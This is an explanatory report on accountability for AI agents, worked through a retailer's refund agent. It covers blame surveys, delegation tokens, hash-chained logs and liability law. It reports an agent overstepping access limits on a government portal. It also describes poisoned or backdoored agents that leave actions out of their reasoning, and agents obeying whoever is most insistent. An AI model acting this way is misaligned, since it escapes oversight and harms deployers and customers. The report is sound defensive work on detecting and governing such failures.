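If a company doesn't decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's actions, people may blame the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a fictional case in which a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts to do so. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, the user specifically ordered the hacking, and the average scores were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

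The retailer's agent is closer to the first situation, because the retailer sets the goal of resolving complaints and the agent chooses how. An agent cannot repay the money or screen the next set of traces, even though blaming it feels natural in that situation.

### Whether agents create a new gap

One argument that agents create a new responsibility gap is that they lack what makes an employee accountable. A company can hold an employee responsible for a refund because the employee knows who the manager is, can explain the decision and has a job to lose. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents had no reliable way to tell owners from strangers, and often satisfied whoever was most insistent. An owner who can't count on an agent to follow the right person has less control over it than a manager has over an employee. *The Accountability Horizon* goes further and proves that accountability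 is impossible under certain formally defined conditions, so the result applies to a particular company only if those conditions hold there.

The opposing view is that companies already have the necessary duties but fail to carry them out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, and advise companies to manage them under existing security frameworks. Security teams had to close old accounts, avoid shared passwords and vet suppliers long before agents existed. Letting strangers give instructions to software that can run any command would be careless whether or not the software used AI. However, the agencies acknowledge in the same guidance that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

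Hu, Huang and colleagues offer a way to keep people responsible even in a complicated system. They first define how much a party contributed to a harm:

contribution of party *p* = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without *p*'s decisions]

A party is then responsible if its contribution is above zero and a reasonably informed organisation in its role would have foreseen the harm, so deliberate ignorance is no excuse. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators or certifiers.

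The formula is less helpful when several parties do the same thing. The shopping backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted worked 97.1% of the time with 100 altered traces and 99.7% with 200. Suppose two dishonest suppliers each sold the contractor 100 altered traces. Without either one, the other's traces would still have been enough:

0.997 − 0.971 = 0.026

Each supplier's contribution would be under 3%, even though each planted enough altered traces to create a working backdoor on its own. If they had sold 50 altered traces each, removing either supplier would almost certainly have prevented the attack, and each one's contribution would be about 97%. Doubling the number of altered traces would therefore make each supplier look far less responsible. A duty to screen everything one sells avoids this problem, because whether a supplier breaches it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

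The second view explains most of what could go wrong for the retailer, since ordinary security duties already cover the forgotten trial version, the shared account and the unscreened traces. The first view is more convincing when agents instruct one another or depend on outside tools, because there may be no existing job that covers those interactions.

### What surveys show about ownership

In Baron's report of a survey on who is primarily responsible for agents' identities and access, only 9% of organisations had no clear owner, fewer than headlines suggest. Security was responsible in 28%, development or engineering in 21%, IT in 19% and identity specialists in 9%. Baron lists as a key finding that no single team owns this work, but the answers show that companies choose different teams, not that each company lacks one.

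Strata, which sells identity software, draws a similarly unsupported conclusion in its summary of a survey it commissioned. It describes an "ownership vacuum" because responsibility lay with security teams (39%), IT departments (32%) or AI security teams (13%). More usefully, the summary also reports that only 23% of organisations had a formal, company-wide strategy for managing agents' identities.

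Fewer companies seem able to prove what an agent did. In Baron's survey, 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, though some of these could do so fairly well. While 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it, only 25% agreed strongly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 84% in the Strata-commissioned survey doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Okta, another identity vendor, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

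Companies may also be too confident that they can see their agents. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence that they could, but 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. At least half of respondents must have given both answers (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). Some may have become confident because they found the unknown agents, although 41% had found them more than once.

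Every sponsor of these surveys sells a product marketed as a fix for the problem, and all the figures depend on what respondents said about their own companies. The figures are good reason to suspect a gap, but the retailer will learn more by checking its own agent.

### Four questions to ask about each part of an agent

The retailer should list every data source its agent depends on and every action it can take. For each one, it should ask:

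1. Who can change it, or change the rules for it?
2. Who would notice if something went wrong?
3. Who can stop it?
4. Who bears the loss?

The person running the review should put these questions separately to support, finance, IT and the contractor, and ask for a person's name wherever possible. A team's name can hide the fact that nobody in the team has accepted the job. If nobody can answer, the entry is "none". If people give different answers, or two parties share a role without an agreed division of work, the entry is "two". A first review of the retailer's agent might look like this, with job titles in place of names:

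| Data source or action | Who can change it? | Who would notice? | Who can stop it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Contractor's lead engineer | **None** | **Two:** lead engineer, head of IT | Retailer |
| The 4,000 traces | **Two:** trace supplier, contractor | **None** | Contractor's lead engineer | Retailer |
| Policies and product documents | **Two:** sellers, policy manager | Support manager | Support manager | Retailer |
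| Courier's tracking page | Courier | **None** | Head of IT | **Two:** retailer, courier |
| Paying a refund | Finance manager | **Two:** finance manager, support manager | Finance manager | Retailer |
| Looking up a parcel | Head of IT | **None** | Head of IT | Customer whose address leaks |
| Refunds by the old trial version | **None** | **None** | **None** | Retailer |

Twelve of the 28 answers need attention. Having two answers to a question can be as dangerous as having none, because the finance manager and the support manager may each leave the weekly refund check to the other. When two parties have good reason to edit the same data, the retailer needs to know which of them made each change. Two answers about who bears the loss usually mean that the contract doesn't assign it or that the parties read the contract differently.

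Some problems don't show up in the marks. The contractor can stop bad traces from reaching the agent, but the retailer bears the loss if they get through. Customers suffer if their addresses leak, but they can't notice the leak in time or stop it. The reviewer should therefore also compare the last two columns to find people who could prevent a loss but wouldn't share in it.

The retailer also needs to test whether the person named in the table can act when needed. For example, it could ask the finance manager one evening, without warning, to stop all refunds, and time how long it takes. Each hour of delay could cost up to $10,000 in a fast refund attack. If the manager is on holiday and nobody else has the password, the correct answer to the third question is "none".

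The retailer should shut down the trial version first, since nobody needs it. Next it should find someone to watch the parcel lookups, because a leaked address cannot be recovered, and then decide who checks the refunds. It should repeat the review whenever the model, a tool or a supplier changes, and whenever someone named in the table leaves.

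## Giving each agent an owner, an identity and a record

The review of the retailer's agent found twelve necessary jobs that had either no owner or more than one. The retailer can give most of them a single owner without waiting for new laws or standards. It should start by naming the people responsible, because credentials and logs are of little use if nobody has to act on them.

### One owner for each agent and data source

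The support manager is a sensible owner for the refund agent because they have already been responsible for staff who do the same work. But only the finance manager can currently stop refunds, and only the head of IT can stop parcel lookups. If the retailer makes the support manager the owner, it has to give them both powers and name a deputy to cover holidays.

Each data source needs an owner too. The policy manager could own the returns policies and product documents, and the head of IT could own the courier's tracking page. The contractor's lead engineer should be responsible for the model and the 4,000 traces, but the retailer can insist on that only if the contract requires it.

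Australia already asks much the same of its government agencies. The *Standard for AI accountability* (2025) requires them to appoint accountable officials, name an owner for each AI use that the government's policy covers, and keep a register of those uses. The Digital Transformation Agency, which issued the standard, added rules for AI agents in June 2026. Its *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions. The rules also suggest that agencies decide who is responsible for data from outside websites and services, which would include data from the retailer's courier.

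An agent's owner can share the work of running it with other teams and still be accountable for it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the accounting firm PwC runs an agent system that drafts reports. One team builds and monitors the system, another advises on risk, and specialists check the drafts. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system.

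Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. The retailer could easily forget the last step. If it holds refunds for a day, refunds that a compromised agent requested today will still go out tomorrow unless someone cancels them, even if the agent has been switched off.

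The owner is also responsible for retiring the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes and remove or reuse its memory, tools and logs. The retailer should archive the logs instead, since it may discover a fraud only after retiring the agent.

An owner who lacks the skill or power to intervene takes the blame for an agent's actions without being able to prevent them. IMDA advises companies to check that reviewers know the subject, and to track how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. A reviewer who almost never rejects anything may be approving requests without reading them, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. The retailer could find out by planting some refund requests that it knows to be wrong. Missing a few would be normal, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed, but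 approving 18 of 20 planted requests would mean that the review was not working.

### Credentials of its own

NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This is meant to end the confusion that shared accounts cause.

An API key, in effect a long password for software, works for anyone who obtains it, and so do many access tokens. NIST points out that these credentials do not prove who is using them. In a safer design, the harness signs each request with a secret key, so a thief who copies only the access token cannot use it.

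IMDA adds that a company should issue every agent's identity from one central system and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. At the retailer, the refund agent, the nightly script and each member of the support staff would then appear separately in the payment records. IT could also cut off the refund agent without locking out the staff.

None of these measures reveals whether a model has been poisoned. An agent with a backdoor signs an improper refund with the same valid key it uses for a proper one. Adding the model file's hash to the agent's identity record would reveal only whether the file was replaced after the hash was recorded.

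### Authenticated delegation, step by step

An identity establishes which agent is asking. The payment system also needs to know whether anyone allowed it to ask. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define authenticated delegation as a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action in question. At the retailer it could work like this:

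1. At nine in the morning, the support manager signs in and allows the refund agent to look up parcels and pay refunds of up to $50 until six. An authorization server, which issues permissions, puts those terms into a signed token.
2. A customer reports a broken kettle. The harness obtains a narrower token, valid for that order and for five minutes, and attaches it to a signed refund request.
3. The payment system checks the signatures, the expiry time and the limits, and whether anyone has revoked the permission. Only then does it accept the refund.
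4. If the agent asks a second agent to track the parcel, it passes on a token for one lookup. The second agent cannot pay a refund with it, whatever its model requests.

*AI Identity* (2026) calls the governing rule scope attenuation. If σ is the set of actions that each token permits, starting with the manager's, then every set must fit inside the one before:

σ₀ ⊇ σ₁ ⊇ … ⊇ σₙ

*SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a scheme in which each token lists its issuer, recipient, permitted actions and expiry time. Each token also contains a hash of the previous one, which links the tokens in order. The first issuer must be a human.

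In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the check starts at the newest token and works back to the first, confirming at each step that the signature is valid, that the token grants no more permissions than its parent and that nobody has revoked it. The check never relies on an earlier result, so if the support manager withdraws the morning's permission, every token derived from it fails at its next use.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority being delegated. OAuth, the standard that many websites use to let one application act on a user's account in another, can record who passed authority to whom. It does not itself reduce that authority at each step or take account of what the agent has already done. A payment system that checked only the OAuth token would accept the thousandth $50 refund just as it accepted the first, so it must also keep a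 running total of refunds.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that an approval may lapse while the action it covered is still waiting in a queue. The retailer's payment system should therefore check the permission again when the one-day hold ends. It should reject the refund if someone has revoked the permission, but not merely because the five-minute token has expired.

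The checks add almost no delay. The tokens in *AIP* (2026) took as little as 0.049 milliseconds to verify in their simplest form, and the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay in a working multi-agent system. It rejected every attack in 600 tests. However, those attacks targeted the protocol, so the tests don't show whether it would stop a poisoned agent that already has a valid token.

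### Where the standards stand in late 2026

No finished standard covers all of this. In the United States, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plans in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They proposed applying existing standards such as OAuth to agents, and asked how to trace an agent's action to a human authorization that nobody could later deny. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and says the demonstration project is still planned. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has published a summary of the responses and is still inviting comments ("SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI" in the project's name).

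The planned product is a practice guide with worked examples, built from commercially available technology. It may not fit the retailer exactly, because Booth and colleagues limit the first round to agents inside an enterprise and leave public-facing ones for possible later work.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also at the drafting stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. A working group adopted the draft and replaced it in September with AIMS. Drafts of this kind create no legal duty.

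Companies can adopt Singapore's framework now. Version 1.5, which came out in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a support manager who can approve refunds only up to $100 could not authorise the agent to pay $200. IMDA also says that permissions should generally be non-transferable. An agent can still delegate work under this rule if each sub-agent receives a new token with narrower permissions instead of a copy of the original.

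Delegation is hardest for the retailer to trace between companies. *AI Identity* reports that both NIST's project and industry guidance identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption. The retailer can make its payment system read its own tokens, but the courier's system may not be able to read them. Until it can, the retailer needs its own record of what it asked the courier to do.

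### What a useful log entry contains

Attribution can take a long time even for well-equipped organisations. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the responsible department, did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute contained a misbehaving test agent within an hour because its monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system. An agent's action can be reported only after someone notices it, although the dates do not prove that better logs would have shortened the delay in the Australian case.

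For the $45 refund on the broken kettle, the retailer's log might contain the following entry. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | Refund request 10482, 3 December 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Agent and owner | refund-agent-02, support manager |
| Model version | support-model 3.2, file hash 7c1e…a9 |
| Hash of the context | 4b90…2f (full text encrypted in a separate store) |
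| Memory entries and documents read | Customer note 311, written from a customer's message on 2 November; returns policy, version 14 |
| Tool call | Issue refund: order 58213, $45.00, to the original card |
| Permission used | Token 7731: this order only, up to $50, expires 14:12; derived from the support manager's token 7702 |
| Approver | Support manager, standing approval at 09:00; no separate approval for this refund |
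| Result | Accepted, payment reference 90217, held until 14:07 on 4 December |
| Hash of the previous entry | e81d…06 |

An investigator can use the hash of the context to confirm that the text in the separate store is the text the model received, though the hash alone doesn't reveal that text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording a hash and the source of each part of the context, along with hashes of the rules, tool descriptions and memories that the harness loaded. If a seller later edits a product document, the retailer can still establish which version the agent read.

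The entry also has to include the details of the tool call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the minimum log fields in the AIMS draft cover the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry with only "issue refund" would look the same whether the money went to the customer's card or a thief's.

The approver field should point to a record that the agent's own software did not write. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's chat window records a click on "confirm", but the authorization server has issued no permission for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that something happened under a user's account. The retailer's approver field should therefore point to the token on the authorization server.

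The log would need little storage space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. If each of the retailer's 5,000 daily conversations produced 20 events, the log would grow by about 51 megabytes a day, or 19 gigabytes a year. The stored conversations would need more space.

### Detecting changes and gaps

Someone who steals through the agent has a reason to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes edits detectable. The hash of each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

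*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an insider changes the amount in entry 400, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a short program that recomputes the chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash as well. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends regularly copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The retailer could send that hash to its auditor each night.

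A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a harness kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. The chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

The retailer's payment provider already keeps its own record of refunds. Comparing that record with the agent's log would reveal refunds missing from the log and logged refunds that never took place. A network gateway outside the agent's control could keep a similar record of parcel lookups.

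The comparison also determines what the retailer can honestly promise. Suppose it tells customers that a person approves every refund above $50. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the exact policy, the period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and how to judge them. One unapproved $60 refund would then disprove the claim, provided the approval records were complete. To support it, the retailer would need evidence covering every refund. If the approval records for one afternoon were lost, the verdict should be "undecidable" rather than "no violations found".

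### Keeping records without exposing people

A log detailed enough to explain a refund also contains names, addresses and complaints. Customers may ask the retailer to erase their data, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain.

*aiAuthZ* resolves much of this conflict by encrypting stored personal content and computing the chain from digests (hashes of the content) and the decisions made. When the retention period ends, the system wipes the encrypted content and adds an entry recording this. The chain can still be verified, and the outcome of each decision remains on record.

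The method has two drawbacks. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, can reveal it, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. The retailer should mix a secret value into each hash and destroy that value along with the content. Erasure also removes evidence. If investigators discover a backdoor two years later, they will know that a refund took place but not what the customer wrote. The retailer therefore has to choose a retention period at least as long as it might take to discover a fraud.

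If customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds, they may not want every shop to know who they are. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system designed to keep such agents anonymous in use but traceable by legal process. A shop sees only the agent's identifier and its signature on each request. The Ministry of Public Security holds the person's verified identity, and the State Information Center holds the record of which pseudonym the agent belongs to. Neither body can link the agent to the person alone, so a legal authority has to compel both separately to find that person.

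He and colleagues argue that only this kind of tracing gives a victim a legal remedy. A shop that observes every step of an anonymous agent's fraud still has nobody to sue. They accept that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, since the barrier between them is organisational, not mathematical. A shop can also link all the requests it receives from one agent, even without learning a name. The study predates the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no measurements. Some of its authors work for organisations that run the system.

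Tracing also ends with the person registered for the agent, who may not be the person at fault. He and colleagues mention the straw man, a real person who registers an agent on someone else's behalf. Poisoning creates a similar problem even when nobody lies about their identity. Tracing the retailer's own agent after a bad refund would correctly identify the retailer, but not whoever altered the agent's training traces.

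### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but governments disagree about how useful that text is for explaining an action such as a refund. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to document an agent's reasoning, and suggests prompting the model to "think step-by-step" so that they can capture it. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

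The backdoor experiments support keeping the text but not relying on it. The agents that Syros and colleagues poisoned often mentioned the trigger in their reasoning, but SilentCall's replies left out the upload. A mention of a trigger is therefore worth investigating, but an innocent explanation is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

Suppose a phrase in a delivery note causes an agent to issue a $45 refund that the customer isn't owed. The agent may write that the customer reported a breakage and that the policy allows a refund. Its identity, permission and tool call will all be valid, and the hash chain will verify. Before accepting the agent's explanation, the support manager should compare the log with the order records. The manager can still detect the problem if those records show no complaint and no returned kettle.

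## Settling who pays: law, contracts and insurance

Suppose the support manager makes that comparison too late. By then, a backdoor has made the agent pay 300 unearned refunds of $200 each in six hours, costing the retailer $60,000. Whoever planted the backdoor owes the money, and so does anyone who received an unearned refund. But the retailer may never find them, so it will try to recover the loss from the contractor, the model provider and its own insurer.

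A claim can rest on a broken contract, negligence (a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm) or strict liability, which applies even to a defendant who was careful. The best-known cases so far concern wrong information and alleged bias, not poisoned models.

### Cases on automated systems

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. A linked page on the website contradicted this, and the airline refused a refund.

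In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument as "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

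Moffatt had to prove the case, but Air Canada lost two points because it produced no evidence. It relied on contract terms without supplying them. It also gave no figure for the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped it. A retailer that cannot produce its agent's logs could lose points in the same way.

The decision has limited reach because a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts and nobody had tampered with the chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A retailer that had screened its traces and capped its refunds could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care.

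*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. US discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, which here means a person or company acting for another, not an AI agent. A federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed on that basis because Workday's tools allegedly took part in hiring decisions, but it dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

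A legal agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but employers cannot inspect the rules Workday's software uses to screen applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that employers keep the right to control the screening even if they never use it, because they can override a result, switch off a feature or end the contract. Chang would hold suppliers liable if their software plays a substantial part in the decision, but not if they only provide a tool, such as a database that doesn't score applicants.

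The case is still undecided. In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed, but lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that this was not a ruling on the merits. In July the judge refused Workday an early appeal while the parties were still gathering evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A win for Mobley would help rejected job applicants more than the retailer, because the discrimination statutes do not cover refund fraud, but it would make it harder for suppliers to say that they only sold the software.

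### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the retailer's case, this applies to the model provider, the contractor and the retailer.

Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about automated systems, and senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defence "narrow but targeted".

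The contractor therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that a stranger altered the traces and that it could not reasonably have foreseen this. That argument is getting weaker. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Because researchers have published working attacks through altered traces, a contractor that builds agents for a living would struggle to argue that poisoning was unforeseeable.

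### European Union law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

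The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day. An agent already in service by then falls under the old rules, although substantial retraining might count as putting a new product on the market.

Software is a product however the supplier delivers it, including as an online service, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A model provider therefore cannot avoid the directive by keeping the model on its own servers. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so the publisher of a free model may escape liability, but a contractor that builds the model into a commercial product does not.

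The directive would not help the retailer recover its $60,000, because it compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that money lost through an agent is not covered. The directive would matter if the retailer sold a home assistant under its own brand and a backdoor made the assistant delete a customer's family photographs. The retailer would then count as the manufacturer, even though the contractor had built the assistant.

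A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and relevant cybersecurity requirements are part of that test. Under the Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The customer could claim the full loss from the retailer without finding the poisoner. The retailer could then try to recover the money from the poisoner under national law.

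The customer would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the customer shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form.

The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could cover a backdoor like the ones Goldwasser and colleagues devised, which no practical test can detect. But member states can depart from it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and Germany will keep it, so a manufacturer could be liable for the same backdoor in Finland but not in Germany.

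If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the customers can instead claim compensation under the EU's data-protection law. The law covers distress as well as financial loss, and the retailer avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the leak.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of their training data or pre-trained components. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only handles refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit could be.

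The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General enforcement of the Act and new transparency rules still began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The postponement also affects compensation claims. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, but an injured person cannot use a breach of the poisoning duty to invoke this presumption until the duty applies.

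The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output and ordered the company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving it. For now, a company that loses money through a poisoned agent has to rely on its contracts and on national negligence law.

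### Who should pay

One view is that the deployer should pay because it chose how to use the agent. The retailer chose to have an agent handle refunds. It set the $200 limit and keeps the savings, and it is the company a harmed customer can identify. But the retailer never saw the training data, and if deployers always paid, nobody earlier in the chain would have much reason to screen that data. A large deployer could pass the cost back through its contracts, but a small one has little bargaining power over a model provider.

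Others would make the provider pay because it controls the training and can check a model once for thousands of customers. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may test how far a provider's duties go. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, after alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. However, the case concerns danger to the public rather than a customer's lost refunds.

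The provider's reply is strongest when the poisoned data was added after it released the model. In that case, the provider never handled the contractor's 4,000 traces and did not know the refund limit. If it had to pay for every backdoor in every modified copy, it might stop releasing models for others to adapt. Krook, writing about criminal law, divides responsibility by type of risk. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks.

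Some losses will have no traceable cause, and an insurance pool could cover these. Each deployer would pay a premium, and the pool would compensate members without having to establish where the poison came from. The difficulty is that poisoned models can make many members suffer losses at once. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance of losing $60,000 in a year. The pool's expected loss is the same whether or not the risks are connected:

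1,000 × 0.01 × $60,000 = $600,000

If the retailers' risks are independent, about ten of them will have a loss in a typical year, so the pool's losses are fairly predictable. If they all use the same model and one attacker can trigger its backdoor everywhere, there is a 1% chance that the pool will owe $60 million. To cover that, it would need reserves a hundred times its expected annual loss. Insured companies may also take less care, though insurers can require checks before offering cover.

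The best arrangement is probably for the deployer to compensate harmed customers first, since customers can identify the deployer, and then recover the money from whoever controlled the poisoned component. An insurance pool could cover losses whose source can't be traced, if it limits its total exposure to any one model and requires members to keep usable logs.

Making the agent a legal person would add little. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes agents that hold their own money and offer their reputation as collateral. But an agent with $500 in its account could not repay $60,000, and its owner could use the agent's legal status to avoid paying the rest. Blycha and colleagues note that no legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, and that existing punishments would not work well on one.

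### The legal attribution gap

Technical systems can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a tool, but Blycha and colleagues argue that this doesn't show who is legally responsible or under what authority the agent acted. They call this the legal attribution gap and express it as six questions that the law must be able to answer for every act. The answers below are for the retailer's loss.

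| Question | Answer for the $60,000 in refunds |
|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | The retailer |
| Did the retailer have authority for the act and pass it on? | It authorised refunds of up to $200, but only for customers who were owed them |
| Does the retailer have legal capacity? | Yes, as a registered company |
| What rights and obligations follow? | A right to reclaim the refunds, and perhaps damages from the contractor |
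| Can anyone enforce them? | Against recipients it can find, and against the contractor within the limits of the contract |
| Who is liable, and for how much? | Unclear until someone shows where the poison came from |

For a single company's refund agent, ordinary law answers most of these questions, though it may take months. It leaves more unsettled when agents from several companies deal with one another, because even the first answer may be uncertain. Blycha and colleagues also want answers as fast as the agents act, in a form a court can use as evidence.

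They compare an agent to a child whose parent is legally responsible. A parent can supervise and correct a child, and the child learns from the consequences. An agent acts too fast and in too many copies for its owner to supervise it this way, and penalizing the owner has not been shown to affect what the agent does next.

Their proposed solution, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each agent to a legally responsible person or company, with legal terms that software can read. The system would check each action against those terms as it happens and could withdraw the agent's authority. The retailer's permission tokens already do part of this inside one company. The architecture would add the legal terms and a register that other companies could consult.

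A victim could use a register to find out whom to approach first, but a register, like an agent's credentials, would not identify who poisoned the training data. Blycha and colleagues list people outside the framework as one of its limits and say that it still needs empirical testing.

### What a contract can settle

The law leaves much of the retailer's loss to its contracts, so their wording matters more than any of these proposals. Standard terms favour the supplier. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a retailer paying $500 a month for a model could recover about $6,000 at most. The suppliers' indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) mainly concerned intellectual-property claims. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused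 by its AI agent.

A downloaded model usually comes with even less protection, because common open-source licences disclaim all warranties. The retailer is most likely to get better terms from its contractor, which wants its business. Duane Morris's lawyers advise companies that buy AI hiring tools to review warranties, indemnities and audit rights, and the same advice suits the retailer. The examples below are invented.

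| Term | Weak version | Version that would help the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about data | The contractor knows of no altered traces | The traces contain no altered sessions, whether or not the contractor knew |
| Audit right | The retailer may request an annual summary | After any incident, an auditor may inspect the traces, their sources and their hashes |
| Duty to report poisoning | The contractor reports confirmed attacks | The contractor reports suspicions within 48 hours, including those raised by other clients |
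| Indemnity | Covers copyright claims | Covers customers' claims and the retailer's own losses from poisoned data |
| Liability cap | One year's fees for everything | A higher cap for poisoning, and none for deliberate tampering |

The contractor has good reason to refuse an absolute warranty for the downloaded model, since nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor. But the contractor can inspect the traces, so a fair compromise would be an absolute warranty for the traces and a promise to run specified checks on the model.

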